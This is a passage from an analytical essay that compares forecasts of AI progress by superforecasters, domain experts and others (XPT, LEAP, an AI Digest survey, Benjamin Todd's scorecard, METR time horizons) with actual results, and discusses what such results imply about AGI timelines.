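Forecasts of benchmark scores give much quicker feedback. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the answered questions are about what AI can do. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

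| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the two groups' views as rival hypotheses, each result favors the experts by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined ratio should be far lower.

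Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. A prior that technology changes slowly helped them forecast hydrogen but hurt their forecasts of language models, and nobody could have been sure in 2022 whether AI would progress as slowly as hydrogen.

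The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

A forecasting contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 is clearer evidence that superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The first year's error could have been bad luck, but repeating it suggests that they gave too little weight to the first year's results.

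### Two misses at LEAP

Later surveys show the same pattern, with a smaller gap between the groups. In Wave 4 of the LEAP panel, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

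The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. An expert who predicted 14% was expecting about two. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

In April and May 2026, Wave 8 panelists forecast METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

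The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Superforecasters were no more cautious than experts this time, since they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028 and experts expected it by 2030.

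People who study these measurements professionally have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40, at a time when Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

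METR updated its measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is already at the top of Cotra's range. In the spring, the best 80% horizon was about an eighth as long as the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about five hours, well above all three of LEAP's medians. This conversion is rough because METR has also changed its set of tasks.

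### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, and that AI experts were closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred. He took many of the forecasts from LEAP, on which he is a panelist.

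| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

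The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Clay Millennium Problems in about 2054. Levent Alpoge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Todd has a stake in his finding that almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, so the finding vindicates him. He also chose which forecasts to compare and used his own judgment to grade the less precise ones, including the projections in his article. But he reports his own misses in detail, and anyone can check the benchmark and revenue numbers.

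His verdict on company leaders is the easiest to question. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. But 18 months is three times as long as they predicted, and an error that large could turn a five-year AGI forecast into 15 years.

The date of scoring also matters, because anyone who counts misses before the deadline will find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias. In October we can already know that a forecast for December was too low, because the benchmark has passed it, but we can't yet know that one was too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it won't count as a miss until the year is over. The same problem affects LEAP's two forecasts and Cotra's, all of which people judged months before they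 were due. It doesn't explain the errors in the FrontierMath forecasts, which will remain far too low whatever happens in December.

### A full year of forecasts

A survey about 2025 avoids this problem because its questions ran to the end of the year. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of them through its newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

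| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
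| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one clear underestimate (Cybench) and one modest overestimate (SWE-Bench Verified). The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect, though partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and the model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high.

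Respondents were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. The survey gave an outdated revenue figure, but even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with between 70% and 87% for each of the five benchmarks.

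These forecasters expected AGI sooner than most people do, and they predicted FrontierMath scores far more accurately than LEAP's panel did. They predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Half a year later, Todd, who was on the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the other panelists predicted less. This is some evidence for the priors of people who expect fast progress, though these forecasters may just have been following the benchmark more closely.

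### When a benchmark tests a prior

A benchmark result favors one prior over another only if people with those priors predicted different results.

Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still predict the same benchmark scores. As Epoch AI points out, someone may expect AGI late because he thinks scores will rise slowly, or because he thinks they will rise quickly but be weak evidence of how close AGI is. Ege Erdil has argued for the second view. Someone who agreed with him could have predicted every score in the table correctly and still expected AGI to take decades, so the scores give him no reason to expect it sooner.

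In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, so comparing their scores tested their priors. The two groups scored about equally well. On a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, the average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second. If the groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

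The draw makes sense because the higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-Bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports similarly mixed results for the organization's staff, who expect AGI early. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, but overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench. The ranks are impressive, though they cover only staff who chose to publish their names.

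The AI Futures Project adds that a naive reading would put HLMI on track for 2030, because the typical respondent expected it then and was about right on benchmarks. That reading is naive because respondents who expected HLMI later were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would put it on track for their dates too.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 was a sharper test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes having taken seriously an argument that much larger training runs would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes. Suppose a forecaster had given this argument a 20% chance of being right, and thought that eight hours by August had a 50% chance if it was right and almost none if it was wrong. GPT-5's result should have lowered the forecaster's confidence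 in the argument from 20% to about 11%. Someone with Erdil's view of benchmarks would have learned nothing about AGI from this result.

Even a sharp test like this mostly measures F(t), the timing. Boris, who set q at 0.3, might think that AI will master every task with a checkable answer but never learn to run a company. High scores on FrontierMath wouldn't be evidence against that view.

### How much the benchmarks leave out

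Benchmarks mostly contain the kind of task Boris expects AI to master. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people METR times are new to the project, and they are slower than the people who normally do such work.

Recent results on messier work are much less impressive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)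 tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster can therefore be right about METR's horizons and badly wrong about how much work AI will take over. The gap doesn't show that METR measured anything wrongly, because the tasks differ.

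METR's time horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly change their doubling rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counted them as equal steps would have misjudged how fast AI was improving.

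*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends running many contests on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, then giving the most accurate forecasters more weight on long-range questions. That seems sensible, but it may not change the long-range forecasts much. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk by 2100, so giving the accurate forecasters more weight would have left those forecasts almost unchanged.

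So far, the only AGI forecasts that could be proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast of 2060 can't be shown to be too early until 2060, and if AGI arrives before then, people will argue about whether it has. One of the first questions that will get a definite answer is the tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. AI experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.
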